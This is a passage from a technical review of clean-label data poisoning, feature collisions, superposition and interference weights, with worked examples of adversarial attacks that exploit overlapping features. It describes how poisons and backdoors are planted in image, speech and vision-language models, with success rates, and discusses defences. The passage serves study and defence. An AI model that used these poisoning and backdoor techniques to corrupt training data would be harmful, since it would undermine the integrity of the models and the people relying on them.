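Shafahi and colleagues also attacked a small CIFAR-10 classifier while training all of its layers. They gave a poisoned frog image nearly the same activations as an airplane image and retrained the network. This time, the decision boundary hardly moved, and the single poison failed. Retraining instead changed the earlier layers so that the frog's activations returned to the region occupied by other frogs, while the airplane's stayed with those of other airplanes.

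According to the researchers, the collision exploited flaws in the earlier layers, and training on the poison with its correct label repaired those flaws. They compare this to adversarial training.

To make the attack work, the researchers made about 50 poison images from different base images and blended a faint copy of the target into each one. The attack succeeded about 60% of the time when the target was a bird and the poisons were dogs. When the targets were airplanes and the poisons were frogs, it succeeded for 53% of randomly chosen airplanes and 70% of the 50 airplanes that the network had classified with the least confidence. It failed if the poisons all came from one base image, if they lacked the faint copy of the target, or if the researchers skipped the search for matching activations.

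Even in the successful attacks, the boundary rotated by only a fraction of a degree. Retraining moved the activations of both the target and the poisons across it. The network couldn't easily learn features that separated the target from 50 varied images that all contained traces of it. This is weaker evidence about collisions because those traces gave the poisons and the target some visible content in common.

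Schwarzschild and colleagues reproduced this setup and reached a 92% success rate, but some of the poisoned images no longer looked like their labels. The rate fell to 51% when they used a more common training method and randomly cropped and flipped the training images. In a separate test, flipping the target image horizontally reduced the success rate to 7%. Feature collision almost never worked on networks trained from scratch, succeeding 1.33% of the time on CIFAR-10.

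Together, these experiments suggest that collisions are easy to produce against fixed features and that further training can undo them. A collision in a network remains for as long as the network stays frozen. If the vault's goal feature came from a frozen network, for instance, broken glass that triggered it once would always trigger it. Retraining could remove that collision, but only if someone noticed the glass and labeled it correctly. The experiments don't show that repairing one collision removes others.

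Training can also create collisions. *Safety-Efficacy Trade Off* (2026) examines backdoor attacks, in which a model learns to respond wrongly to any input that contains a trigger, such as a small patch. Here, the poisoned images have false labels. Training moved their activations, and those of other images with the trigger, toward the average for the class named on the label, until the network represented these images almost identically. The two results are compatible because training tends to group images by label, which separates a correctly labeled frog from an airplane but merges a falsely labeled image with the wrong class.

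### Surrounding the target

Shafahi and colleagues could produce a collision only if they knew the weights of the network they were attacking. *Transferable Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Deep Neural Nets* (Zhu, Huang and colleagues, 2019) studies attacks made without the weights. Near collisions tend to be specific to one network because activations are arranged differently in each. Searching for a collision in several networks at once helps only a little. It also places a condition on the poison for every number in every activation vector, and so many conditions tend to leave visible traces of the target in the poison.

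Their alternative, the convex polytope attack, surrounds the target with several poisons instead of placing each one on top of it. It looks for poisons p₁, …, pₖ such that

f(t) = c₁f(p₁) + … + cₖf(pₖ),

where none of the c's is negative and they add up to 1. In other words, the target's activation vector is a weighted average of the poisons' vectors.

The attack works because the last layer is linear. Suppose two poisons labeled "diamond" have activations (0.5, 2.5) and (2.5, 1.5). The broken-glass target, at (1.5, 2), is halfway between them, so its score is the average of theirs, and any weights that give both poisons a positive score also give the target a positive score. Zhu and colleagues also proved the converse, that if the target is not a weighted average of the poisons, some linear classifier will label all the poisons as the attacker wants but not the target. A collision is the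 special case in which the poisons and the target have the same activations.

The looser condition is more likely to hold in an unfamiliar network, because the target can be anywhere inside the region that the poisons enclose. The researchers used 18 of their own networks to make five poisoned ship images for each of 50 target frog images, then tested them on eight other networks with frozen features. Feature collision succeeded at most half the time on each of the eight, while the polytope attack succeeded nearly half the time or more on most of them.

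Training every layer of the network reduced the polytope attack's success rate almost to zero when the attack used only the last layer's activations. When the researchers surrounded the target at several layers at once, the success rate rose above 60% on networks with the same designs as their own, but not on an unfamiliar design. The polytope attack's advantage over feature collision also shrank in stricter tests by Schwarzschild and colleagues, where both attacks succeeded 7% of the time against frozen networks that the attacker hadn't seen.

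### Poisoning without a collision

Huang, Geiping and colleagues (2020), in *MetaPoison*, showed that clean-label poisoning doesn't require a feature collision. They searched directly for poisons that cause a network trained on them to mislabel the target. Solving this exactly would mean training a network to completion after each small change to the poisons. MetaPoison instead simulates two steps of training, measures how close the network has come to mislabeling the target, and adjusts the poisons to bring it closer. It averages the result over 24 partly trained networks so that the poisons don't depend on one set of weights.

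On a pretrained network with every layer still training, this attack reached 100% success with about 25 poisons among 50,000 images, and the poisons didn't need to contain faint copies of the target. When the researchers plotted the activations from one successful attack, the poisons didn't overlap with the target or sit among the images of the target's class, but retraining still pushed the target across the boundary. The researchers had no simple explanation for this.

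MetaPoison also worked on networks trained from scratch. With 1% of the training images poisoned, it succeeded 40% to 90% of the time, depending on the network and the classes. Feature collision scored 0% in the same setting, where there are no existing features to collide in. Successful poisoning is therefore not evidence of a collision unless someone also examines the activations.

### Finding poisons by their neighbors

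A collision places the activations of a poison labeled "frog" among those of airplanes. Peri, Gupta and colleagues (2019), in *Deep k-NN Defense Against Clean-label Data Poisoning Attacks*, used this mismatch to find poisons. For each training image, their method looks up the k images with the closest activations and discards the image if its label isn't the most common one among them. If k is more than twice the number of poisons, the poisons can't outnumber the genuine airplanes among those k images.

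The researchers tested the method on sets of poisons that had succeeded without a defense. It removed 799 of 800 feature-collision poisons along with 0.6% of the clean images, and all 510 polytope poisons along with 4.3% of the clean images. None of the attacks then succeeded. The method depends on the poisons being close to the target's class, as the researchers acknowledge, so it may not find poisons like MetaPoison's.

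Han, Atefi and colleagues (2026), in *SAGE*, retested the defense on CIFAR-10 with 500 feature-collision poisons and found that it removed far fewer. It removed an average of 34 when each color value could change by up to 8 on the 255-point scale, and 115 when the limit was 22. The attack's success rate still fell from 15–35% to 10% or less, probably because the pixel limit kept most of the poisons from reaching the target's region, which made them hard to detect but also limited the harm they did.

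Their own method, SAGE, compares training images with 22 examples that an expert has checked, including two known poisons. It found at least 489 of the 500 poisons on average, and no attack succeeded. Checking images by eye is much less reliable. Han and colleagues cite a study in which 48 professional annotators missed more than 86% of poisons of this general type.

### Clean-label poisoning in 2025 and 2026

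Feature collision now serves mainly as a baseline for stronger attacks. In tests by Han and colleagues, a refinement of the polytope attack that keeps the target near the center of the poisons succeeded 95% to 100% of the time against frozen features. Gradient matching, which chooses poisons that push the weights in the direction the attacker wants, succeeded 75% to 100% of the time on networks trained from scratch. *DRL-CLBA* (2026) still uses feature collision to plant backdoors in speech classifiers, by giving correctly labeled recordings nearly the same activations as recordings from another class that contain a trigger.

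Developers often freeze a large pretrained encoder, a network that converts images or text into activation vectors, and train only a small classifier on top of it. Lu, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks on Pre-trained Feature Extractors*, tried to reduce the overall accuracy of such classifiers with poisons equal to 3% of the training data. Accuracy fell by 29.5% in one setting and 39.4% in another when the poisons could look like anything, but by only 2.5% and 4.4% when they had to resemble normal images. The attack worked better when the researchers first identified which activation vectors would lower accuracy and then searched for normal-looking images that produced them.

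Similar methods work on models that generate text or images. *A Survey of Safety on Large Vision-Language Models* (2025) describes Shadowcast, an attack that uses a model's image encoder to choose faint noise to add to training images. Models trained on these images confused Donald Trump with Joe Biden, and the attack worked across different model designs. *Disguised Copyright Infringement of Latent Diffusion Models* (2024) considers image generators that work from an encoder's compressed representation. An innocent-looking training image can have almost the same representation as a copyrighted picture, so a generator can learn the copyrighted content from it. However, passing the image through the encoder and then the matching decoder reveals the copyrighted content, because the decoder receives only the representation.

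Attacks on the encoder's own training usually don't use feature collisions. CLIP, a widely used encoder, learns from images paired with captions, and *Pre-training CLIP against Data Poisoning with Optimal Transport-based Matching and Alignment* (2025) defends against attackers who pair images with false captions. *ToxicTextCLIP* (2025) traces such attacks back to 2022 and poisons the text instead of the images. False captions are better suited to a network whose features are still forming because they don't require a collision.

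Researchers are still studying clean-label attacks on large models. *CBV* (2026) aims to plant backdoors in vision-language models without knowledge of their design, weights or training procedure. According to *HalluProbe* (2026), clean-label backdoors are generally less effective than those that use false labels, but they are harder to detect.

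## How features in superposition activate one another

A collision attack matches one activation vector to another regardless of which features make up each vector. In a network that uses superposition, a layer represents more features than it has dimensions, and each activation vector is a sum of overlapping feature directions. Features unrelated to diamonds can therefore raise the readout for "diamond present", and some combinations of them produce exactly the vector that a diamond would.

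### What a readout picks up

Elhage and colleagues studied superposition in a model small enough to inspect completely. Its input is a list of n feature values, x₁ to xₙ, and its hidden layer has only m dimensions, where m is smaller than n. Every feature i has a direction wᵢ in the hidden layer, and the activation vector is

h = x₁w₁ + x₂w₂ + … + xₙwₙ.

To read feature j, the model projects h onto that feature's direction. If the directions have length 1, then

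readout of j = xⱼ + the sum of xᵢ(wᵢ · wⱼ) over every other feature i.

The first term is the feature's true value, and the sum is the interference. The overlap between two directions, wᵢ · wⱼ, is 1 if they are the same, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposite.

In the vault example, suppose the diamond feature has the direction (0.8, 0.6), the spotlight feature (0, 1) and the guard feature (1, 0). The spotlight's overlap with the diamond is 0.6 and the guard's is 0.8, so a spotlight of strength 2 and a guard of strength 1.5 each add 1.2 to the diamond readout. With a threshold of 2, neither is enough to make the diamond feature fire, but together they raise the readout to 2.4 and it fires.

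### Why sharing dimensions pays

Overlapping directions cause interference, which worsens a network's performance. Networks still learn them because most features are sparse, meaning that they are absent from most inputs. For example, few photographs show a diamond and few sentences mention one.

Shi and colleagues give the simplest case, in which two features share one dimension. Each feature is independently 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise. A network could store only the first feature and always output 0 for the second, which gives an expected squared error of p. It could instead store both in opposite directions, as h = x₁ − x₂, and decode a positive h as the first feature and a negative h as the second. This fails only when both are active, which happens with probability p². The features then cancel and the network outputs 0 for both, so the expected error is 2p². Sharing reduces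 the error from 0.01 to 0.0002 when each feature is active 1% of the time, but increases it when each is active more than half the time.

This arrangement needs a nonlinear step. A linear readout of the second feature would be −1 whenever the first was active, no matter how rare both features were. In the model Elhage and colleagues studied, each readout therefore passes through a ReLU, which turns negative numbers into zero. Training reduces the squared difference between the outputs and the original feature values, giving more weight to important features.

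This model was trained on five features with a two-dimensional hidden layer. When the features were often active, the model gave each of the two most important features its own dimension and left out the other three. When each feature was zero 80% of the time, the model represented four of them as two opposite pairs. At 90%, it represented all five, with directions forming a pentagon.

The trained model makes most of its errors on rare inputs. As features become sparser, inputs with at most one active feature dominate the loss, so training does little to prevent mistakes that occur only when several features are active together. Someone searching for spurious activations would look for those combinations.

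### How a negative bias hides interference

When only one feature is active, negative overlaps do no harm because the ReLU removes whatever they contribute to the other readouts. Positive overlaps falsely raise the other readouts, but a negative bias, a fixed number that the model adds to a readout before the ReLU, can cancel small increases. If an active feature adds 0.1 to its neighbor's readout, a bias of −0.1 brings that readout back to zero.

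The bias also reduces the readout of a feature that is present. In the pentagon, neighboring directions are 72 degrees apart and overlap by 0.309, while more distant ones overlap by −0.809. If one feature is active at full strength, its two neighbors each have a readout of 0.309. A bias of −0.309 reduces their outputs to zero, but it also lowers the active feature's output from 1 to 0.691.

Elhage and colleagues found that their models compensated for this by lengthening the feature directions. Making each direction about 20% longer and setting the bias to −0.447 would restore the output for a fully active feature to 1 and keep its neighbors at zero. The correction is exact only when the feature is fully active. A feature with a true value of 0.5 would have an output of only 0.276, and one below 0.309 would have an output of zero.

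A stronger bias therefore prevents more spurious activations but also suppresses more weak signals. The bias is also the same for every input, so a bias that cancels the interference from one neighbor isn't enough when two are active.

### When features add up to a collision

Shi and colleagues work through a smaller example with three directions 120 degrees apart in a plane. Any two of them overlap by −0.5. If one feature is active with value t, its readout is t and the other two readouts are −t/2. The ReLU sets the negative readouts to zero, so the model recovers all three values exactly from two numbers.

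If all three features are active with the same value, their directions cancel, and h is the zero vector. An input with no active features also gives the zero vector, so the two inputs collide and no later layer can distinguish them.

Adding the same amount to all three features leaves both activations unchanged, so the map from features to activations has a null space here. Interference in superposition can therefore produce a collision even if earlier layers lose no information.

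The collision in the triangle hides features that are present. It can't cause spurious activations as long as feature values are never negative, because every overlap is negative, so each active feature can only lower the readouts of the others. The pentagon has positive overlaps, so it can also cause spurious activations.

Suppose "diamond present" is one corner of the pentagon, and its two neighbors are "red curtain" and "open window". If the curtain and the window are fully active and the diamond is absent, the sideways parts of their directions cancel, and their sum is the same vector that a diamond of strength 0.618 would produce. With the bias and lengths given above, the diamond's output is 0.447. The curtain and the window have outputs of zero, even though they are present, because their directions overlap by −0.809 and they suppress each other.

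In this example, interference and collision describe the same event. The curtain and the window interfere with the diamond's readout, and the complete activation vector also matches that of a weak diamond. Even a more sophisticated decoder that selected the fewest features needed to explain the vector would make the same mistake, because it would select one diamond over a curtain and a window. If each feature is active 5% of the time, independently of the others, this pair occurs together in only one input in 400.

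Most interference is less complete than this. In a layer with hundreds of dimensions, a few unrelated features can raise the diamond's readout even though the rest of the vector looks nothing like a diamond's.

### How small the overlaps can be

A network can arrange its feature directions well or badly, but geometry limits how well it can do. For n directions of length 1 in m dimensions, where n is at least m, the squares of all the overlaps between different features add up to at least

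n(n − m)/m,

counting each pair twice, once for each feature's readout.

The proof uses a table of all the overlaps, including each direction's overlap of 1 with itself. The n diagonal entries add up to n, so the table's eigenvalues also add up to n. At most m eigenvalues are nonzero, because the directions have only m dimensions. The sum of the squared eigenvalues is therefore smallest when m of them equal n/m, which gives n²/m. This sum equals the sum of every squared entry in the table, so subtracting the n ones on the diagonal leaves a minimum of n(n − m)/m for the sum of squared overlaps between different directions. For the triangle, the minimum is 1.5, which is the sum of the squares of its six overlaps of −0.5.

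Dividing by the number of entries gives the mean squared overlap, which is at least (n − m)/(m(n − 1)) for n features in m dimensions. The largest overlap is at least the square root of this number, a limit known as the Welch bound. A network with 400 features in 100 dimensions must therefore have at least one pair with an overlap of about 0.087 or more in absolute value.

Reading each feature along a direction other than its own doesn't avoid the limit. Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, point out that two features with overlapping directions can both be read perfectly if each one's readout is at right angles to the other's direction. But this can't work for all features when they outnumber dimensions. Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó (2026), in *Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic*, prove that the minimum mean squared interference is the same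 for any choice of readout directions, provided each readout registers its own feature at full strength.

Feature capacity shows how the overlaps affect a single feature. It is the share of a dimension that the feature has to itself:

capacity of i = |wᵢ|⁴ / the sum of (wᵢ · wⱼ)² over all features j, including i.

A feature whose direction overlaps no other has a capacity of 1. Each feature in the triangle has a capacity of 1/(1 + 0.25 + 0.25), or 2/3, and each in the pentagon has 2/5. The capacities can't add up to more than m, so 400 features in 100 dimensions have an average capacity of at most 1/4.

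Features need not have equal capacities. Elhage and colleagues defined this measure as feature dimensionality, and *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks* (2022) used it to study a toy model with a somewhat different loss. Many features got either a full dimension or nothing, depending on how much they mattered to the loss, and Shi and colleagues note that a middle group could share dimensions when the feature values were sparse enough. The risk of interference therefore depends on which feature serves as the goal. A "diamond present" feature that mattered greatly during training might have a dimension to itself, and then no combination of other features in that layer could raise its readout. A feature that mattered only moderately would be more exposed to interference.

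Some overlaps can also be very large even when the average is low. Borobia and colleagues give the example of a network that reuses one set of perpendicular directions several times. If 400 features used 100 such directions, four features to a direction, the total squared overlap would be at its minimum, but each feature would completely activate the three others that share its direction.

They also examined 40 published sets of directions from five families of language models. Most came from sparse autoencoders, which are networks trained to rewrite activation vectors as sums of a few directions chosen from a large learned collection. Under the best possible linear readout, random directions had almost exactly the minimum interference, while the published sets had 0.6% to 20% more. Sparse autoencoders trained on a randomly initialized model were close to the minimum, so the excess seems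 to come from what the language models learned. The excess is small, though, and the directions are only estimates of the features the models use.

### Ordinary inputs and chosen inputs

The same overlaps can be nearly harmless on ordinary inputs but serious on deliberately chosen ones. The network with 400 features in 100 dimensions is the clearest example, assuming that its features are either 0 or 1 and its overlaps are as small as possible on average. Its root-mean-square overlap is then about 0.087.

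If five unrelated features are active, some of their overlaps with the diamond feature will be positive and others negative, so they partly cancel. The typical interference is about 0.087 × √5, or 0.19, compared with 1 for a real diamond. With twenty unrelated features, it is 0.39. But if someone chooses twenty features that all have positive overlaps of typical size, nothing cancels, and the interference is 20 × 0.087, or about 1.7, which activates the diamond feature more strongly than a real diamond would.

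It takes fewer features to imitate a diamond's signal if they are the ones with the largest positive overlaps. If the overlaps follow a bell curve, the top twenty features would add about 3.6 to the readout, and the top five alone would add about 1.1, which is enough to match the signal from a real diamond. Five random features typically change the readout by a fifth of that signal.

Chance interference also matters in this network. With a threshold of 0.5, five random active features would make any given absent feature fire on about one in 200 inputs. With 395 features absent, about two would misfire on each input. A real network would presumably need more dimensions, fewer active features or better filtering to avoid this. An interference of 1, however, would be 5 times the typical size, and random combinations would produce it for a given feature on fewer than one in a million inputs.

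These calculations assume that each feature can be set independently, but an actual optimizer can change only the input or the world. Some combinations of features may not occur in any possible image, and others may occur only in images of very strange rooms. The calculations show how much interference a combination would cause, but not how hard it is to produce. Researchers test this difficulty directly by attacking small models in which they know every feature.

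Guarantees against interference can cover typical inputs or chosen ones. The simplest guarantee uses the coherence μ, which is the size of the largest overlap between any two features. If at most k features are active and none has a value above 1, the interference can't exceed k × μ. In the example, μ is at least 0.087, so even with an ideal arrangement, this bound guarantees interference below 0.5 for at most five active features. With random directions, some pairs overlap by about 0.4, and the bound guarantees this for only one active feature.

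Garg and colleagues proved that there isn't much room to improve on this simple rule. They asked how many dimensions a layer needs for a fixed linear readout to recover each of n features to within an error ε, for every input with at most k active features. For a fixed ε, about k² log n dimensions are enough, and in the sparse settings they consider, at least about (k²/log k) log(n/k) are necessary. Doubling the number of active features therefore requires almost four times as many dimensions. The total number of features can grow exponentially with the number of dimensions, provided that few are active at once.

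The proof that so many dimensions are necessary works by finding a harmful combination. If the layer is too narrow, any large enough group of features contains a pair that interferes by more than ε/k. There are so many of these pairs that one feature must be in 2k of them, as the one whose readout the others disturb. At least k of those 2k interfere in the same direction, because they can only be positive or negative. Activating those k features together changes the readout by more than ε. (If they are all negative, the result is a missed feature instead of a false alarm.)

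Adding a bias and a ReLU doesn't change this result much. Garg and colleagues showed that separating inputs with a feature from inputs without it still takes nearly k² dimensions, even with a separate threshold for each feature. A ReLU filters out interference on sparse inputs, but not for every combination of active features. Decoders that solve an optimization problem for each input need only about k log(n/k) dimensions, but a single network layer doesn't normally solve such a problem.

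A much narrower layer is enough if rare failures are acceptable. Vompa (2026), in *High-probability guarantees for linear accessibility in feature superposition*, considered k active features picked without reference to their directions, which are random. Without other noise, the interference stays below ε for every feature, with probability at least 1 − δ, if

m ≥ (2k/ε²) ln(2n/δ).

The number of dimensions needed grows in proportion to k, the number of active features, rather than k². With 400 features, five of them active, keeping all interference below 0.5 with 99% probability takes about 450 dimensions. In simulations with up to 4,096 features and 512 dimensions, a closely related approximation predicted the failure rate well when failures were rare.

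Vompa's guarantee doesn't cover an optimizer, because an optimizer can choose features according to their directions. A layer can therefore be wide enough for ordinary use but much too narrow to withstand an optimizer's search. The gap between k and k² shows how much the two required widths can differ, but neither result gives the exact width at which a trained network becomes vulnerable.

Borobia and colleagues found that, in the worst case, each of the 40 sets of directions they examined has at least one feature that no linear rule can read reliably when too many features can be active together. The threshold ranges from 13 to 45 features across the sets, and is 4 to 40 features higher for random directions. These figures are for the most vulnerable feature and the worst combination of active features, so they don't show that the language models misread features in normal use.

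### Which features overlap

So far, the features have been independent, but features of real data often occur together. Elhage and colleagues found that their models gave perpendicular directions to features that always occurred together when there was room. When there wasn't, the models placed those features side by side, with positive overlaps. Features that never occurred together tended to get opposite directions.

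*From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (2026) shows that positive overlap between correlated features can be useful. If diamonds nearly always lie on blue cushions, seeing a cushion is evidence of a diamond, so interference from the cushion feature makes the diamond readout more accurate on average. The paper's toy models used this kind of interference when their hidden layers were small or training penalized large weights.

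Interference that is useful when two features occur together causes errors when one occurs without the other. *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (2026) notes that spurious activations become more likely as the overlap between two features grows more positive. An optimizer that had removed the diamond could raise the diamond readout by leaving the cushion in place.

In a layer with more room, most of the interference can instead come from unrelated features. Elhage and colleagues trained a model with ten dimensions on two groups of ten features, in which the features of a group always occurred together. The directions within each group were almost perpendicular, so most of the overlap was between features from different groups. If the diamond and its surroundings formed one group, the surroundings would barely affect the diamond's readout, and the interference would come from things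 not normally found in a vault. Ordinary photographs of the vault would then reveal little about which combinations cause trouble.

### Interference weights in a toy model

Overlapping features also affect the connections between layers. The direction a network uses to write one feature may overlap with the direction it uses to read another, and that overlap connects the two even if they have no reason to influence each other. Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025) call such connections interference weights in *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*.

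One experiment uses the original toy model again, this time with 100 features in 20 dimensions. The model's task is to pass every feature through unchanged, so an ideal version would connect each input feature only to its own output. In the trained model, the effective connection from feature i to output j is the overlap wᵢ · wⱼ. All the connections between different features are therefore interference.

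When a network's task is less obvious than the toy model's, researchers need another way to recognize interference weights. One method is to remove a connection and measure the change in the loss. If the loss falls or stays the same, the connection wasn't helping. Another is to train the model twice from different random starting points. In the toy model, the useful connections agreed between the two versions, while the interference weights were unrelated.

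A connection's size doesn't reliably show whether it is useful or just interference. Olah and colleagues built a second model, with 128 features in 16 dimensions, that computed a more complicated function. Its useful connections and interference weights overlapped in size, so no cutoff could separate them. *Matryoshka attribution* (2026) later used a trained method to rank the connections in a toy model of this kind. Keeping only the highest-ranked connections gave a lower loss than the original model.

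Olah and colleagues describe their results as very preliminary. They suggest, but aren't fully convinced, that researchers studying what a model has learned can probably ignore interference weights for many purposes, including alignment. The case for ignoring these weights is weakest when an optimizer is searching for ways to activate a feature, because they are real connections in the network and the optimizer can use them whether or not they helped during training.

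### Interference weights in a small language model

In *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) looked for interference weights in a one-layer transformer trained on ordinary text and computer code. The model has 2.9 million parameters and a vocabulary of 4,096 tokens. Its components pass information to one another through a shared vector of only 256 numbers.

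The researchers first approximated one part of the network with 4,096 learned features. They then calculated how every token, text position and feature directly affects the features, the output scores and the attention pattern, which controls how much the model draws on each earlier token. This represented the model as 331 million separate connections, or virtual weights.

For example, the model reads the word "ACETYLCHOLINE" in pieces and should predict "E" after the token "IN". But the largest direct weight from "IN" to any output is the one to "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training data. Any effect this weight has makes the prediction worse, so it probably exists because thousands of connections have to pass through the same 256 numbers, which prevents training from setting this one separately.

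The weight does little damage because other parts of the model lower the score for "utions" in the contexts where "IN" appears. Turner and colleagues scored weights by effectiveness, an estimate of how much a weight changes the model's predictions, and helpfulness, the average increase in loss when they remove it. The weight from "IN" to "utions" was about 1,000 times less effective than the most effective weights from "IN", and its helpfulness was negative. The most effective weight was to "T" and the second most effective was to "E", both plausible continuations.

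Only some large weights are interference. A feature for Chinese text had its largest weights to pieces of Chinese characters, as expected. But a feature that responded mainly to the ends of words in French and other European languages had its largest weights to tokens in Arabic script.

To find out how many of the weights mattered, the researchers removed them in order, starting with the least effective. Removing 45% had almost no effect on the loss for new text, which was originally 3.38 nats. Removing 70% raised it by about 0.01 nats, and removing 85% raised it by 0.07. (A nat is a unit of information, and a lower loss means better predictions.) Removing the smallest weights first instead raised the loss more. Performance was much worse when only 1% of the weights remained, which is about the number of parameters in the original model.

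Almost half the weights in a random sample of 7,765 were helpful on average, though many had effects too small to matter. These results therefore don't mean that 70% of the weights are harmful. Harmful weights were also common, but the most effective helpful weights were at least ten times as effective as any harmful one. Training had evidently kept harmful connections from having much influence on ordinary text.

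Both scores are averages over ordinary text, so they can't rule out strong effects on unusual inputs. The weight to "utions" is nearly harmless only as long as something else counteracts it. One could search for a context that keeps "IN" but lacks the tokens that suppress "utions", but Turner and colleagues didn't try this.

### Connections into features

The "utions" example concerns an output, whereas spurious feature activation requires interference in the connections that lead into a feature. Most of the detailed examples in this study concern outputs, but weights into outputs make up only about 37% of the virtual weights. About 32% lead into features, and the rest affect attention. Turner and colleagues found that the weights into features and attention were generally less effective and less helpful than those into outputs. As with outputs, size was a poor guide to importance, and the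 most effective weights were mostly helpful.

One closely examined feature fires strongly only on line breaks, mainly in repetitive lists of declarations in computer code. Judging by the size of its weights, it should respond to something else. Its largest positive weights come from positions in the text, its weight from the line-break token is small, and its strongest negative weights come from other kinds of blank space.

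The large position weights have little effect because positions also reach the feature through attention, and the two contributions nearly cancel. The remainder is roughly constant and at most about 30% of what the feature needs to fire. The main signal comes through attention from nearby pieces of code. The negative weights stop the feature from firing on other blank space in the same places.

This feature works correctly despite large connections that seem unrelated to it. The cancellation has the same effect as a negative bias, but it depends on two paths staying in balance. For text positions, the balance holds across the contexts the researchers tested. This example doesn't show whether other features rely on balances that an unusual input could upset.

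Larger models show hints of similar connections. In earlier work on Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial language model, Anthropic researchers found many virtual weights between features that were never active together in millions of tokens of text. They suspected that these were interference weights but had no further evidence. If they were right, ordinary text would never reveal what these connections do, and an input that activated the first feature in a pair in a new context might also activate the second.

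## Attacks through interference in small models with known features

Researchers know every feature and overlap in a small model built for these experiments, so they can search for an input that makes interference add up and then check whether the overlaps explain why the attack worked. The experiments show that superposition can make a network vulnerable, but it is harder to tell how much of the vulnerability comes from the overlaps and how much from giving the network too few dimensions for its task.

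### How small changes add up

An attacker can falsely activate a feature by changing many unrelated features slightly. Suppose a layer represents 100 features in 20 dimensions, and the diamond feature's overlap with each of the others is about 0.2 in size, positive for some and negative for others. Raising one positively overlapping feature by 0.1 adds only 0.02 to the diamond readout, which a negative bias easily cancels. But if the attacker raises every positively overlapping feature by 0.1 and lowers every negatively overlapping one by the same amount, the 99 contributions add up to about 2, twice the signal from a real diamond of strength 1. Raising or lowering each feature by 0.1 at random would typically move the readout by only 0.2. If the other features are absent and can't go below zero, the attacker can use only the positive overlaps, but these still add about 1.

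Gorton and Lewis suggest that this is why attacks on image classifiers look like noise. The features have nothing in common except their overlap with the target, so faint traces of a curtain, a window frame and dozens of other things, some added and some removed, would look more like static than like a diamond. They also argue that errors can build up from layer to layer, because features that fire wrongly in one layer become inputs to the next. Both ideas are plausible, but they can't be tested in the toy models, which don't use images and have only one hidden layer.

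With a limited budget, changing every feature equally isn't the best strategy. To raise the readout of feature j as much as possible, the attacker should change each feature i in proportion to its overlap with j, wᵢ · wⱼ. If the directions have length 1 and the whole change has length ε, the readout rises, before the bias and the ReLU, by

ε / √(capacity of j).

A feature with a dimension to itself has a capacity of 1. An attacker who changes the features by a vector of length ε can raise its readout by at most ε, and only by increasing the feature itself. With 100 features in 20 dimensions, the average capacity is at most 1/5, and the same size of change can raise the readout of a feature with capacity 1/5 by up to 2.24ε. Changing only the other 99 features can raise it by up to 2ε, twice as much as changing only the feature itself.

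### Vulnerability as superposition forms

Elhage and colleagues tested this in the toy model that compresses a list of features and reconstructs it. They let the attacker change the input by up to 10% of the average input's length. They first searched for attacks with gradient descent, but when features were very sparse, the ReLUs output zero 99% of the time, which left no gradient to follow. This problem, called gradient masking, can make a vulnerable model seem robust. They therefore calculated the best attack on each feature from the overlaps and used whichever one harmed the model most.

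As Elhage and colleagues made the features sparser, superposition formed and vulnerability to adversarial examples more than tripled. This vulnerability closely tracked the number of features per dimension. The formula above suggests why, since the squared change in a readout is ε² divided by the feature's capacity, and average capacity falls as more features share each dimension. More training data may not help, because superposition can be the best solution for sparse features even with unlimited data. Elhage and colleagues were still hesitant to say how much superposition contributes to adversarial examples in practice.

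Gorton and Lewis extended the experiment with 30 models, each with 100 equally important features and 20 dimensions. The data ranged from dense, with every feature always active, to sparse, with each feature active 10% of the time. They also changed the attack, because the best attack on one readout may not cause the most error overall. Their attack added a little noise to the input to get around the gradient masking, then took a single gradient step. Vulnerability again rose with superposition. When they reran the original attack, the correlation between vulnerability and features per dimension was about 0.99.

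The one clear exception was that vulnerability to the gradient attack dipped at the sparsity levels where the model stored its features in opposite pairs. Gorton and Lewis have no firm explanation but conjecture that the pattern of the overlaps matters as well as their total. Opposite pairs, like the triangle of three features, have only negative overlaps, so they can't cause spurious activation.

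Changing the sparsity changes the data as well as the superposition, which complicates the comparison. Gorton and Lewis think this makes their result an underestimate, since sparser inputs leave fewer ReLUs open for an attack to work through. The comparison model has no superposition, but it has too few dimensions for its features and discards much of its input, so "three times as vulnerable" is not a comparison with a reliable network. The error in these experiments also includes missed features and wrong strengths, not just features that fire when they shouldn't.

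### Predicting an attack from the overlaps

A classification task makes it easier to tell a real error from a change in the right answer. In *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition*, the first version of their paper on interference, Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025) divided the input into k groups of numbers, one for each class. The correct class is the one whose group has the largest sum. The network compresses the input into m dimensions, fewer than k, and then computes a score for each class. After an attack, the researchers could add up the groups again. They counted the attack as successful only if the network's answer had changed and the correct answer had not.

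In a typical attack on a network with seven classes and two dimensions, the attacker changed the numbers for several classes other than the one it wanted the network to choose, and the changes seemed arbitrary. The paper's first proposition explains this pattern.

Let vᵢ be the direction along which the network stores input number i, and w the direction it uses to read a class. The attacker wants to move the network from the current class, s, to a target class, t. Changing each input number i by δᵢ changes the gap between the two scores by

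δ₁v₁ · (wₜ − wₛ) + δ₂v₂ · (wₜ − wₛ) + …

This is the dot product of two lists, the changes δᵢ and the numbers vᵢ · (wₜ − wₛ). The second list is fixed by the network. If the first has a fixed length, the dot product is largest when the two lists point the same way, a fact known as the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality. The best attack is therefore

δᵢ ∝ vᵢ · (wₜ − wₛ).

In these networks, training gave all the numbers in a group nearly the same direction, and the network also read the group's class along that direction. The attack therefore changes each group according to how much more its class overlaps with the target class than with the current class.

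An example with three classes in two dimensions, adapted from one in the paper, shows the effect. Each class has one input number. "Diamond" has the direction (1, 0) and "glass" has the direction (0, 1). The attacker wants the model to classify glass as diamond. If the third class, "guard", has the direction (0.71, 0.71), it overlaps the other two equally, and the best attack doesn't change its input. If its direction is (0.71, −0.71), the best attack changes the inputs for diamond, glass and guard in the proportions 1, −1 and 1.41, so guard's input changes the most even though guard is neither the original class nor the target.

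Suppose the input is 0.8 for diamond, 1 for glass and 0 for guard, so the correct answer is glass. An attack of length 0.15 on the second layout changes these values to about 0.875, 0.925 and 0.106. Glass is still the largest, but the small amount of guard shifts the scores to 0.95 for diamond and 0.85 for glass, so the network outputs "diamond".

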